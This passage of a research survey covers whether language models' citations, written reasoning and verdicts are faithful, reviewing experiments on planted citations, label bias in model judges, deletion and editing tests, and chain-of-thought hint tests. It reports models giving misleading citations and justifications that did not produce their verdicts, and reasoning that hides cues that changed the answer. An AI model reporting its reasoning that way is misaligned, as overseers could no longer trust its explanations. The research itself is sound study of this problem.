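Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found much lower rates in a controlled reproduction, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

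They subtract the rate at which the model would have cited the document without the planted words. The difference is the attributable rate, the part that the planting caused. For relevant but uncited documents, the results were:

| Questions | Citations that moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

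Subtracting the control rate doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The control rate is zero because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model had not cited that document for that claim.

Khan and Bhuyan's stricter counting explains some of the gap. They included cases where the planted words did not reappear in the answer, and they counted a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence. If they had accepted a citation anywhere in the answer, the NQ rate would have been 17.8%. The four words they planted appeared in at least 60% of answers even without planting, so counting only answers that contained those words could raise that rate to roughly 30% at most.

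The rest probably comes from the model, the planted words and the citation format. Wallat and colleagues planted the exact words that Command R+ marks as supported by each citation. Qwen doesn't mark these words, so Khan and Bhuyan chose the four consecutive words with the most letters. They also allowed only one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. In the original experiment, a statement could have several citations, so the model could cite the altered source as well.

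The two studies' results are closer for random documents, at 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on NQ, which contains the same kind of questions. They differ mainly for documents that already looked relevant.

The control was important for interpreting another version of the test, where the altered document was one the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited it somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time, but the figure was 100% without any planting, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected documents that the model cited.

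They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This isn't very surprising, because the training rewarded correct answers regardless of which document the agent cited.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of all these results. The model may cite the altered document because it now contains the planted words and the prompt says to answer from the documents. Even so, a citation that changes while the answer stays the same is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

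### Withholding or swapping the evidence

Other tests examine only the verdict, not the citation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims and gave the models only evidence written for other claims, so they should have declined to give a verdict. A judge with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and 33 of those verdicts matched the ones it had given with the right evidence. A judge with 27 billion parameters gave a verdict on 21 claims, 17 of which matched its earlier verdicts.

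So for those 33 claims, the smaller judge's verdict did not depend on having the relevant evidence. It may have learned the answer in training or made the same guess twice. Any quotation it gave when it had the evidence could still have matched the human marks perfectly.

*MM-SCALE* (2026) applies a similar test to models that rate the morality of an action from a picture and a description. When a model's explanation cited the picture, the researchers replaced the picture with a gray patch and checked whether the rating moved by at least one point. The rating often stayed the same. Ratings moved much more often when the explanation cited the text and they replaced the text.

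The paper cautions that a gray patch is an unusual input and may affect the model in unintended ways. This would be a bigger concern if the ratings had changed, since an unchanged rating is harder to attribute to the unusual input. However, the description may have contained enough information to support the same rating.

In law, the cited evidence is often a rule or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models on four legal tasks. When the prompt required the models to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67–100% of answers. But swapping the authority changed the verdict in a much smaller share of cases.

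In one task, models judged whether the facts of a human rights case showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life. The researchers then kept the facts the same but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture. Between 31% and 59% of verdicts changed, depending on the model.

This result is weak evidence against the model, because even a perfect judge would not change its verdict in every case. Half of the 30 cases violated Article 8 and half did not, so if none violated Article 3, a perfect judge would change its verdict in only 50% of them. Sadhu and colleagues accept that two articles can legitimately lead to the same verdict, and treat cases where the correct answers differ as the clearer test.

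In another task, the model had to choose the legal holding that matched a cited precedent. Replacing the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 22% of its choices. But the surrounding text stayed the same, and a competent lawyer could often choose the right holding from that text without knowing the case's name.

The study's most useful feature is a baseline for harmless edits, because without it a reader might think the article caused changes that any rewording would produce. Rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts in the five models tested. The swap altered more verdicts than rewording did in every model, so the verdicts depended somewhat on the article.

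### Changing what the model does not cite

All these tests change the evidence itself. A judge's verdict may also depend on something its explanation leaves out, such as the invented dates that influenced judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) study this as rationalization bias, the tendency of model judges to give convincing reasons that did not produce their verdicts.

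Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose the better of two summaries and explain why. In the main experiments, the two summaries had nearly the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs. One judged 94 of them to be ties, and the other judged 92.

The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed only their labels. One condition had no labels, and another labeled the first summary as the work of a language model and the second as the work of an older extraction program. A third reversed those labels, and a fourth attached a badge with no relevant information. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose the first summary when it gave its verdict directly.

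| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Reversed labels | Irrelevant badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding the original labels changed at least 460 of Gemma's 1,000 verdicts, so those verdicts depended on something other than the summaries. Reversing the labels moved the judges' preferences in the same direction as the original labels had, so the judges weren't simply favoring summaries labeled as the work of a language model. The paper describes this shift as following the false labels in one place and resisting them in another. The safest conclusion is that the labels affected the verdicts for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

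Tapwal and colleagues also compared the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They report an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 already means two texts are unrelated. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to differ that much, so these figures are hard to trust.

Researchers tested a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge first writes notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. The labels then had almost no effect. When the researchers revealed the original labels after a first verdict under reversed ones, judges changed their verdict in 5–22% of cases, compared with 76–85% when they judged directly.

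Much of this stability comes from ties. Judges using the procedure called 82–94% of the unlabeled pairs equal, while judges giving direct verdicts never did. Ties were usually the right answer here, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences that a label could change. The paper treats resistance to labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. Researchers can separately test whether the scores follow from the notes by editing the notes and checking whether the scores change.

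### Deletion makes strange text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require deleting words from the input, and models can behave strangely on the fragments that remain, as GPT-2 did in tests by Vafa and colleagues. The probability may therefore fall even if the deleted words were no more important to the verdict than the others.

Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the marked words alone. In four of the six datasets, it was more accurate on such fragments than the version trained on whole texts, and the gain was substantial in one. Part of the original model's loss of accuracy there seems to have come from unfamiliarity with fragments. But retraining produces a different model, so the result shows how well a model could use the evidence without showing how the original model used it.

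Another response is to remove words less abruptly, by blanking out each one at random with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that such tests can reward a method just for giving high scores. If one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the test keeps three of them on average. If another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the test keeps one on average, even though both methods rank the words in the same order.

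Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. This makes the comparison fairer, but the text is still unnatural because the model receives blanks in place of words.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the selected words, alter the rest of the text, and measure how much of the original prediction survives. They repeat this with 50 random selections of the same size from the same text. If deletion damages a text regardless of which words are removed, it should damage the random versions too. The "win rate" is the share of random selections that preserve less of the prediction than the selected words do.

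In 18 of 56 English tests that used deletion, the attribution method's win rate against this baseline was below 50%, which is worse than chance. The method had often given the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

The tests were also repeated with the gaps filled by words from other texts. For one Llama model on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention weights was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filling, so the same explanation looked very good with one edit and worse than random with the other. For a Qwen model on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much stronger evidence because the result doesn't depend on the choice of edit.

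Basu and Chakraborty then compared win rates with the IoU between the selected words and the words people had marked, using three models and about 400 texts for each. The correlation was between -0.04 and 0.04 for every model. The models were small, and the study could have missed a weak correlation of up to about 0.14. But on this task, an explanation's overlap with human marks gave almost no information about whether it passed the intervention test.

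### Backup evidence hides reliance

Deletion can also miss evidence that the model used if the rest of the input is enough for the same verdict. In the comment with two insults, comprehensiveness was only 0.001, although the marked insult alone fully supported the verdict.

Using both measures helps because a citation with high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness may give one of several adequate reasons, while one that scores low on both probably contributed little by itself. The comparison with an empty input is essential because the insult would also look sufficient if the model always answered "attack".

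Carton and colleagues remove random portions of the marked evidence and plot how sufficiency and comprehensiveness change. For film reviews and personal attacks, sufficiency mostly fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, so several marked words probably carry the same information. Reading-comprehension questions mostly showed the reverse, so their marked words probably work only in combination.

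If a model may have had a second reason for its verdict on a clinical note, a researcher could also correct the passage behind that reason. This works only if the researcher can guess what the reason is. If it is something the model learned in training, no edit to the note will remove it.

### The second logic trap

Ju and colleagues make a more basic objection, the second of their logic traps. Deleting a word and measuring the change in probability is itself an attribution method, so a researcher who uses deletion to grade another method is measuring how closely the two methods agree, and may mistake that agreement for faithfulness.

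Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with three methods for explaining a BERT model's verdicts on film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg considers likely replacements for each word. HEDGE replaces the words around a phrase with padding tokens, which carry no content. They then graded all three methods with each kind of edit, where higher scores are better.

| Method | Graded by deletion | Graded by replacement | Graded by padding |
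|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |

Each method scored best on the test that resembled how the method worked. A second scoring formula produced the same three winners. The padding result is slightly less striking than it looks, because that test padded the words a method ranked as unimportant, while the deletion and replacement tests altered the important ones. The reversal between deletion and replacement doesn't have this problem.

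The same problem affects newer comparisons. *From Scoring to Explanations* examined models that rate teaching quality from about 6,000 transcript segments. It compared reasons written by language models with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes by comparing predictions with and without it. Deleting the sentences SHAP selected typically changed the ratings more than deleting those selected by the written reasons, and the paper concludes that SHAP is more faithful. But the test favors SHAP, which chooses sentences by the effect of leaving them out.

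Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods at all. This seems right if the ranking is meant to show which method is most faithful in general, but it's less convincing when a researcher cares about one particular change. An auditor who wants to know whether a verdict would stay the same if a diagnosis were corrected can find out directly by correcting it and rerunning the model. Deleting the diagnosis might give a different result, but the two results would not contradict each other, because they test different kinds of reliance.

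### Deleting a sentence or correcting it

Error-detection tests usually either delete the cited sentence or replace it with a corrected one. The table shows what each result supports, assuming that the change in the verdict is larger than harmless edits produce.

| Edit | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | The verdict relied on the sentence being there, or the gap itself had an effect | The verdict did not need the sentence, perhaps because other evidence was enough |
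| Correct the sentence | The verdict relied on the part that was wrong | The verdict did not depend on whether the sentence was right, perhaps because the model had another objection |

Deleting the cited text can't show that a model recognized an error, because the diagnosis detector from the earlier example would pass that test too. It can also create a new reason for an "error" verdict, because a note without a diagnosis may look incomplete.

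Correcting the error, as in Zhang and Beheshti's clinical pairs, exposes the diagnosis detector and largely avoids the problem of strange text. The main drawback is that someone has to know the right answer. An auditor reviewing a model's flags on new hospital notes often won't know it and may have to delete the cited text instead.

A correction also changes the wording, so a model might respond to the name of a particular bacterium whether or not it fits the patient. A researcher could check for this by swapping in a second wrong bacterium. If the model stops flagging the note only when the bacterium fits, its verdict depends on the error. If it also stops flagging the note for the second wrong bacterium, it was probably reacting to the first one's name. A stricter test would keep the bacterium and edit the symptoms so that the bacterium becomes the right diagnosis. The quoted sentence would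 then be identical in both notes, and a model that had compared it with the symptoms should flag only the original.

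## Does the verdict depend on the evidence the model wrote down?

Those edits all change the note, but a researcher can instead edit what the model wrote about it. Each word a language model generates can depend on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier words. So when a model quotes its evidence before giving its verdict, as in Zhang and Beheshti's prompt, the verdict can depend on the quotation as well as the note.

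A model's verdict can depend on the note but not on the evidence the model quoted, or the reverse. Suppose a model always quotes the diagnosis and then answers "error" because it has just quoted something as wrong. Its verdict will change if a researcher replaces the quotation with "none", but not if the researcher corrects the note. Another model may reach its verdict by comparing the bacterium with the symptoms in the note. If a researcher replaces its quotation with a harmless dosage, it may still answer "error" because the note still names the wrong bacterium.

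The second model's original quotation was still faithful. Editing written evidence therefore tests whether the written text helped produce the verdict, which is a narrower question than whether the evidence was faithful. This matters to a clinician who wants to correct a model's list of findings and expects the verdict to change accordingly.

### Editing a list of errors

*How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) ran this test on models that grade machine-written text. Three open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters graded news summaries and short stories on one quality at a time, such as coherence or factual consistency. Each model first listed the errors it found, with the passage, an explanation and a severity from 1 to 5 for each. Then it gave the text an overall score from 1 to 5.

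The researchers edited the list and had the model regenerate the score. They changed the severity numbers, used a language model to make the explanations sound milder or harsher, deleted errors, and added invented ones. Their most drastic edit added a "critical error" that covered the whole text, with the maximum severity and an explanation that it completely compromised the text's quality. The table shows the share of scores that changed, from the least to the most responsive of the three models.

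| Edit to the list | Stories (HANNA) | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (QAGS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers lowered by 2 | 21–35% | 22–48% | 21–42% |
| Wording milder by 2 levels | 34–59% | 39–47% | 19–32% |
| Both | 65–93% | 55–86% | 43–56% |
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 22–57% | 28–68% | 21–60% |
| Wording harsher by 2 levels | 19–20% | 33–60% | 8–29% |
| Both | 26–75% | 61–79% | 36–59% |
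| Critical error added | 19–44% | 50–71% | 24–51% |

Even the critical error left at least 56% of story scores unchanged for every model.

Terentowicz and colleagues give more detail on one representative case, in which Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B judged the factual correctness of SummEval summaries. When they removed all but one error from the list, only 32–37% of scores changed. When they lowered the severity of every error by two, 74% of the summaries that had scored 4 still didn't reach 5. Some scores moved the wrong way. For about 10% of the summaries with the top score, lowering every severity by one reduced the score, and lowering it further brought the score back up.

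The researchers conclude that the models respond more to how bad an error sounds than to its severity number, but the results support this mainly for edits that made errors milder. When the researchers lowered severity by two levels, changing the wording affected more scores than changing the number in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but when they raised it by two levels, changing the number affected more scores in seven of the nine.

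It's hard to say how many scores should have changed. A text that already has the lowest score can't go lower, and one serious error may justify the same score as three. The model can also still see the text, where an error deleted from the list remains and an invented critical error doesn't appear, so a careful judge would have reason to ignore both edits. An unchanged score may simply mean the model graded the text directly. Even so, a user can't treat the list as the calculation behind the score. Terentowicz and colleagues found that the natural inference from these lists, that more severe errors would have lowered the score, was wrong in most cases.

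Conflict with the text probably isn't the only reason models ignore such edits. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging a model's response in a health conversation, but left the conversation and response unchanged. The reversed criterion doesn't contradict anything in the response, and the verdict should reverse with it. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The judge also hadn't written the criterion itself, so the experiment is only analogous to editing a model's own evidence.

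### When the written evidence fixes the answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided the problem of not knowing how many verdicts should change. They chose four tasks in which the model's intermediate work determines the correct verdict:

- **RiceChem.** The model marks each item in a chemistry grading rubric true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum.
- **AVeriTeC.** The model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim stands.
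- **TabFact.** The model writes a database query that checks a statement against a table.
- **CRUXEval.** The model traces a short program's variables step by step to predict its output.

Let m be the intermediate work, y the model's verdict, and C(m) the verdict that m implies. The researchers replace m with an edited version, m\*, keep the input the same, and get a new verdict, y\*. They then calculate two scores:

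- F_ID = the share of cases in which C(m) = y.
- F_Strong = the share of cases in which C(m) = y and C(m\*) = y\*.

F_ID measures whether the verdict agrees with the model's own work before any edit. A model can score well on it by deriving the work and the verdict separately from the input. F_Strong also requires the verdict to follow the edit, so the gap between the two scores shows how often the verdict agrees with the original work but doesn't follow the edit.

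The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The averages below come from their scores for each model. The last column is F_Strong divided by F_ID, the share of initially consistent cases in which the verdict followed the edit.

| Task | F_ID | F_Strong | Gap (points) | Followed the edit, if consistent before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.46 | 18 | 72% |
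| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.46 | 24 | 65% |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.22 | 7 | 75% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.23 | 24 | 49% |

TabFact's small gap is a little misleading because few of its verdicts initially agreed with the query, so few could stop agreeing. When a verdict did agree, the models followed the edit about as often as on RiceChem.

Larger models did not always follow edits more often. On CRUXEval, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from an F_ID of 0.74 to an F_Strong of 0.16. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model good at code can work out the answer from the program and ignore the edited trace. Since the edit put a mistake in the trace, the model may well have given the program's true output, which counts as a failure to follow the written evidence but is hardly a failure of reasoning. On RiceChem, where the model has to add up the rubric to get the grade, the same model fell only from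 0.83 to 0.70.

The direction of the edit mattered too. When the model's checklist was wrong, the researchers corrected it, and when it was right, they introduced an error. Most models followed the introduced errors more often than the corrections, which makes correcting the checklist a less promising way to correct the verdict. Some of this difference may come from the choice of cases, because only items that the model had got wrong could receive a correction.

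Somov and colleagues also told the models that someone might have edited the intermediate work and that this work took priority over the input. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised F_Strong on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered it on AVeriTeC from 0.31 to 0.21. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised F_Strong on RiceChem to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but F_Strong fell slightly, to 0.29. Checking only whether the verdicts matched the checklists would have shown a large improvement, even though the verdicts followed edited checklists no more often than before.

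### A verdict that comes before its justification

A masked diffusion model can settle its verdict before it writes the justification printed above it, because it starts with blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied one such model, LLaDA-8B, on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, each supplied with evidence. The model settled its verdict within the first few steps, even when prompted to give the justification first.

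This suggests that the justification usually had little to do with the verdict. Devasier also fixed the wrong verdict in advance and had the model write a justification to go with it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic or invented facts.

He then gave these corrupted justifications back to the model and had it fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 86–89% when it wrote everything itself and 97.1% when given justifications written by people. So the verdict depended heavily on the justification when the justification came first.

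The 57.3% combines 17.2% accuracy on true claims with 73.4% on false ones. To avoid giving the answer away, Devasier blanked out words such as "true" and "supported". He points out that arguments against a claim still contain telling words like "hoax" after the blanking, while arguments in favor lose most of their force. The model followed arguments against a claim 85.6% of the time and arguments in favor 26.6%. Some of the apparent difference in reliance may therefore come from the blanking.

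Verdicts were less accurate when the justification had more influence on them. When Devasier delayed the verdict until the model had written 90% of the justification, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model often had the right verdict early and reversed it as mistakes built up in the justification.

These experiments show that written evidence can change a verdict when a researcher inserts it beforehand, but not that it produced the verdict in an ordinary run. They also cover only one model. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026), another study of diffusion models, notes that earlier work found large differences between tasks and models in how much answers depend on the stated reasoning.

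### Systems in which the verdict has to follow

Some designs ensure that the verdict depends on the written evidence. In *TIGERScore*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to list the errors in a text, with a location, an explanation and a penalty of 0.5 to 5 points for each. The final score is the negative of the sum of the penalties, so deleting a 3-point error from the list raises the score by exactly 3. Terentowicz and colleagues accept that this makes the list fully faithful with respect to the final score, but they say it also lowers agreement with human ratings.

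The guarantee covers only the penalties. If someone rewrites the location or the explanation in a finished list, the score stays the same. The sum also doesn't show why the model imposed a penalty. If the model penalized long summaries by attaching a 3-point penalty to some plausible-looking sentence in each one, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the list would give the wrong reason for the penalty. Jiang and colleagues had people evaluate the explanations, and the evaluators judged 70.8% of them accurate. That figure measures whether the explanations are right about the text, not whether they describe what led to the penalties.

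Somov and colleagues tested a similar design, in which the model passes its intermediate work to a program that computes the verdict. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below 3 points in most cases. They take this as evidence that models had often failed because the computation was hard, not because they ignored their own work. That is plausible for RiceChem, where the model has to add up weighted items. But with the program in place, the model only has to copy the edited list, so the result doesn't show that it would have used the list without the program. On CRUXEval, Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models had been bypassing the trace.

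Jain and colleagues built FRESH, a system that restricts the input instead of the calculation. Its classifier receives only the snippet that an extractor passes on, so it can't use the rest of the text. With 30% of each film review, the best version had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. With 20% of each sentence in a sentiment test, the best F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the full text.

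Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction doesn't explain why the extractor chose a particular snippet or how the classifier used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how the extracted evidence can hide the real reason for a verdict. They imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran whose writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The extractor has learned that "Iran" tends to go with negative reviews, so in effect it predicts a negative verdict before the classifier runs. It has also learned to select the kind of words that people would mark, so it passes on "disappointed", and the classifier predicts "negative" from that word alone. Yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would change the verdict of the whole system. In the same way, an extractor that relies on the date style in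 a clinical note could pass on the diagnosis sentence.

An extractor could also signal the verdict through the positions it selects, regardless of the words in them. Jacovi and Goldberg checked for this by training another network to predict a system's verdict from the positions alone. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' system and 54% for FRESH. They note that this doesn't prove the classifiers used the signal, but nothing in the design prevents it.

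Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first reaches its verdict on the full text, then a selector finds a passage that supports it, and the model must give the same verdict on that passage alone. The selector can no longer influence the verdict, and the model loses no accuracy, since it decides from the full text. This guarantees that the passage is enough for the verdict, but not that it includes everything the model used. Like any sufficiency test, it also needs a comparison with an empty input.

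### Is leaving out a cause unfaithful?

All these explanations leave something out, and researchers disagree about when an omission makes an explanation unfaithful. They disagree most sharply about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

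Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, because a short text can't report everything that happens in a large network. When they ran the test on three small models, it labeled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful in every setting. They then substituted three dots for the reasoning labeled unfaithful. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

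They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question x and reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint.

- Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c). The hint is present, but the reasoning comes from a run without it.
- Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c). The hint is absent, but the reasoning comes from a run with it.

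The professor's hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets. Reasoning that never mentioned the professor could still push the model toward the professor's answer.

This is good evidence that the reasoning influences the answer. It seems to be weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because we would expect the same result if the hint had led the model to write a misleading argument for the hinted answer. Similarly, the extractor that reacts to "Iran" passes on "disappointed", a word that influences the verdict but hides the reason for it.

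Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 answers mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two small models. They say the steady rise in this chance with more attempts fits incomplete reporting better than occasional, random faithfulness. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its answers would also show a steady rise, reaching 89% after 16 attempts. Users also normally read only one answer. And for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of mentioning the hint.

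The model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint had very low precision (36%) and recall (31%). Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and report that their conclusions held.

Leaving out one cause doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. If a model quotes the wrong bacterium and leaves out the symptoms it also used, its citation is incomplete but accurate. The disguised date detector's citation is much worse because it also cites something that made no difference. For an auditor, though, an omission can matter as much as a falsehood. If the hint changed the answer, an explanation that omits it leaves out what the auditor most needs to know, whether or not researchers call the explanation unfaithful.

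### How researchers test the tests

Tests that replace the reasoning with dots, look for a mention of the hint, or edit the reasoning can give different results for the same explanation. To find out which test to trust, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the facts stored in a model.

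They make two versions of a model, one in which Rihanna is a lawyer and another in which she is a researcher. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" is faithful only to the first version. For each version, a good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one.

The "diagnosticity" of a test is its average result over many such pairs. A test gets 1 for a pair if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it scores the unfaithful one higher, so random scoring averages 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B. Most of these tests measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes.

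| Test | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cut the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Add mistakes to the explanation | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase the explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| See whether it helps another model predict the answer | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

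Replacing the explanation with dots was the most reliable test, but on multi-step reasoning it still often ranked the wrong explanation higher. Most of the other tests were close to chance on multi-step reasoning.

In the benchmark, the dots test for Qwen2.5-7B on fact-checking scored 0.83 when it measured the change in confidence, but 0.50 when it counted only changed answers. Few answers changed, so most pairs were probably ties. This is another reason to record a model's confidence as well as its verdict.

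These results depend on whether the editing worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's knowledge by stating the new fact in its prompt. They then checked whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a fourth task, about analogies between capital cities. They consider the analogy results unreliable. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves to match the edits, because models often left the edited facts out of their own explanations.

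Scoring choices can change the conclusion too. In an earlier version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava scored ties as 0 instead of 0.5 and reported that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline. Under that rule, the yes-or-no version of the dots test scored 0.008 on fact-checking, far below chance, mostly because it gave the two explanations the same score.

The method has to supply the explanations itself, so it can't assess faithfulness tests that change the input and have the model write a new explanation, such as tests in which the model reads a clean twin.

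*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a planted cue instead of edited knowledge. The researchers add a statement from an authority that names a particular wrong answer, and establish separately that this cue affects the model's decision. They then test whether three methods can detect the cue's influence on the model's explanation. None found evidence that survived the controls. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the explanation was independent of the cue, since the methods may have missed the connection. It also warns that a bias acquired in training may be weaker than a planted cue and spread across more of the network, which would make it even harder to find.

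## If a model attends to the right place internally, does it use what is there?

Zhang and Beheshti inferred what their models "attend to" from quotations. Researchers with access to a network's internals can read its attention weights directly, and some who did so found cases where a model attended strongly to the right evidence and still gave a wrong answer.

### What an attention weight does

A language model represents each word of its input as a long list of numbers, called a vector. In an attention step, the model updates a word's vector using a weighted average of the vectors for the words it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, so a weight of 0.8 on a word means its vector makes up 80% of the average. Large models repeat this in dozens of layers, with several sets of weights in each.

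A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the effect also depends on what the vector contains. In a simple classifier with one attention step, each word adds its weight multiplied by the push that its vector gives toward the verdict. Suppose such a classifier judges a clinical note:

| Word | Attention weight | Push toward "error" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bacterium's name | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
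| "Fever" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| "The" | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The bacterium gets 80% of the attention but contributes only 12% of the score. If every vector had the same effect on the score per unit of attention, any set of attention weights would produce the same score.

*Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions one correction that accounts for the size of each vector as well as its weight. This helps when a heavily weighted vector is tiny, but a large vector can still point in a direction that doesn't affect the verdict. The correction also doesn't solve the problem Jain and colleagues raised, that the vector at the bacterium's name may already carry information about the fever.

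### The dispute of 2019

By 2019, many papers were presenting attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They found that neither was reliably true.

The main test compared each word's attention weight with a gradient-based score in recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence and mix information between neighboring words. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. For a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. One would expect this difference if mixing between words is much of the problem.

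They also searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention fell mostly on "waste", which looks like a good explanation. Other weights put most of the attention on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

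Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak agreement with other measures but disputed the second argument. The parts of the network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand do not come from any model that would produce them. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. An average film review in the data had 179 words, and there are many ways to combine 179 numbers into the same yes-or-no prediction.

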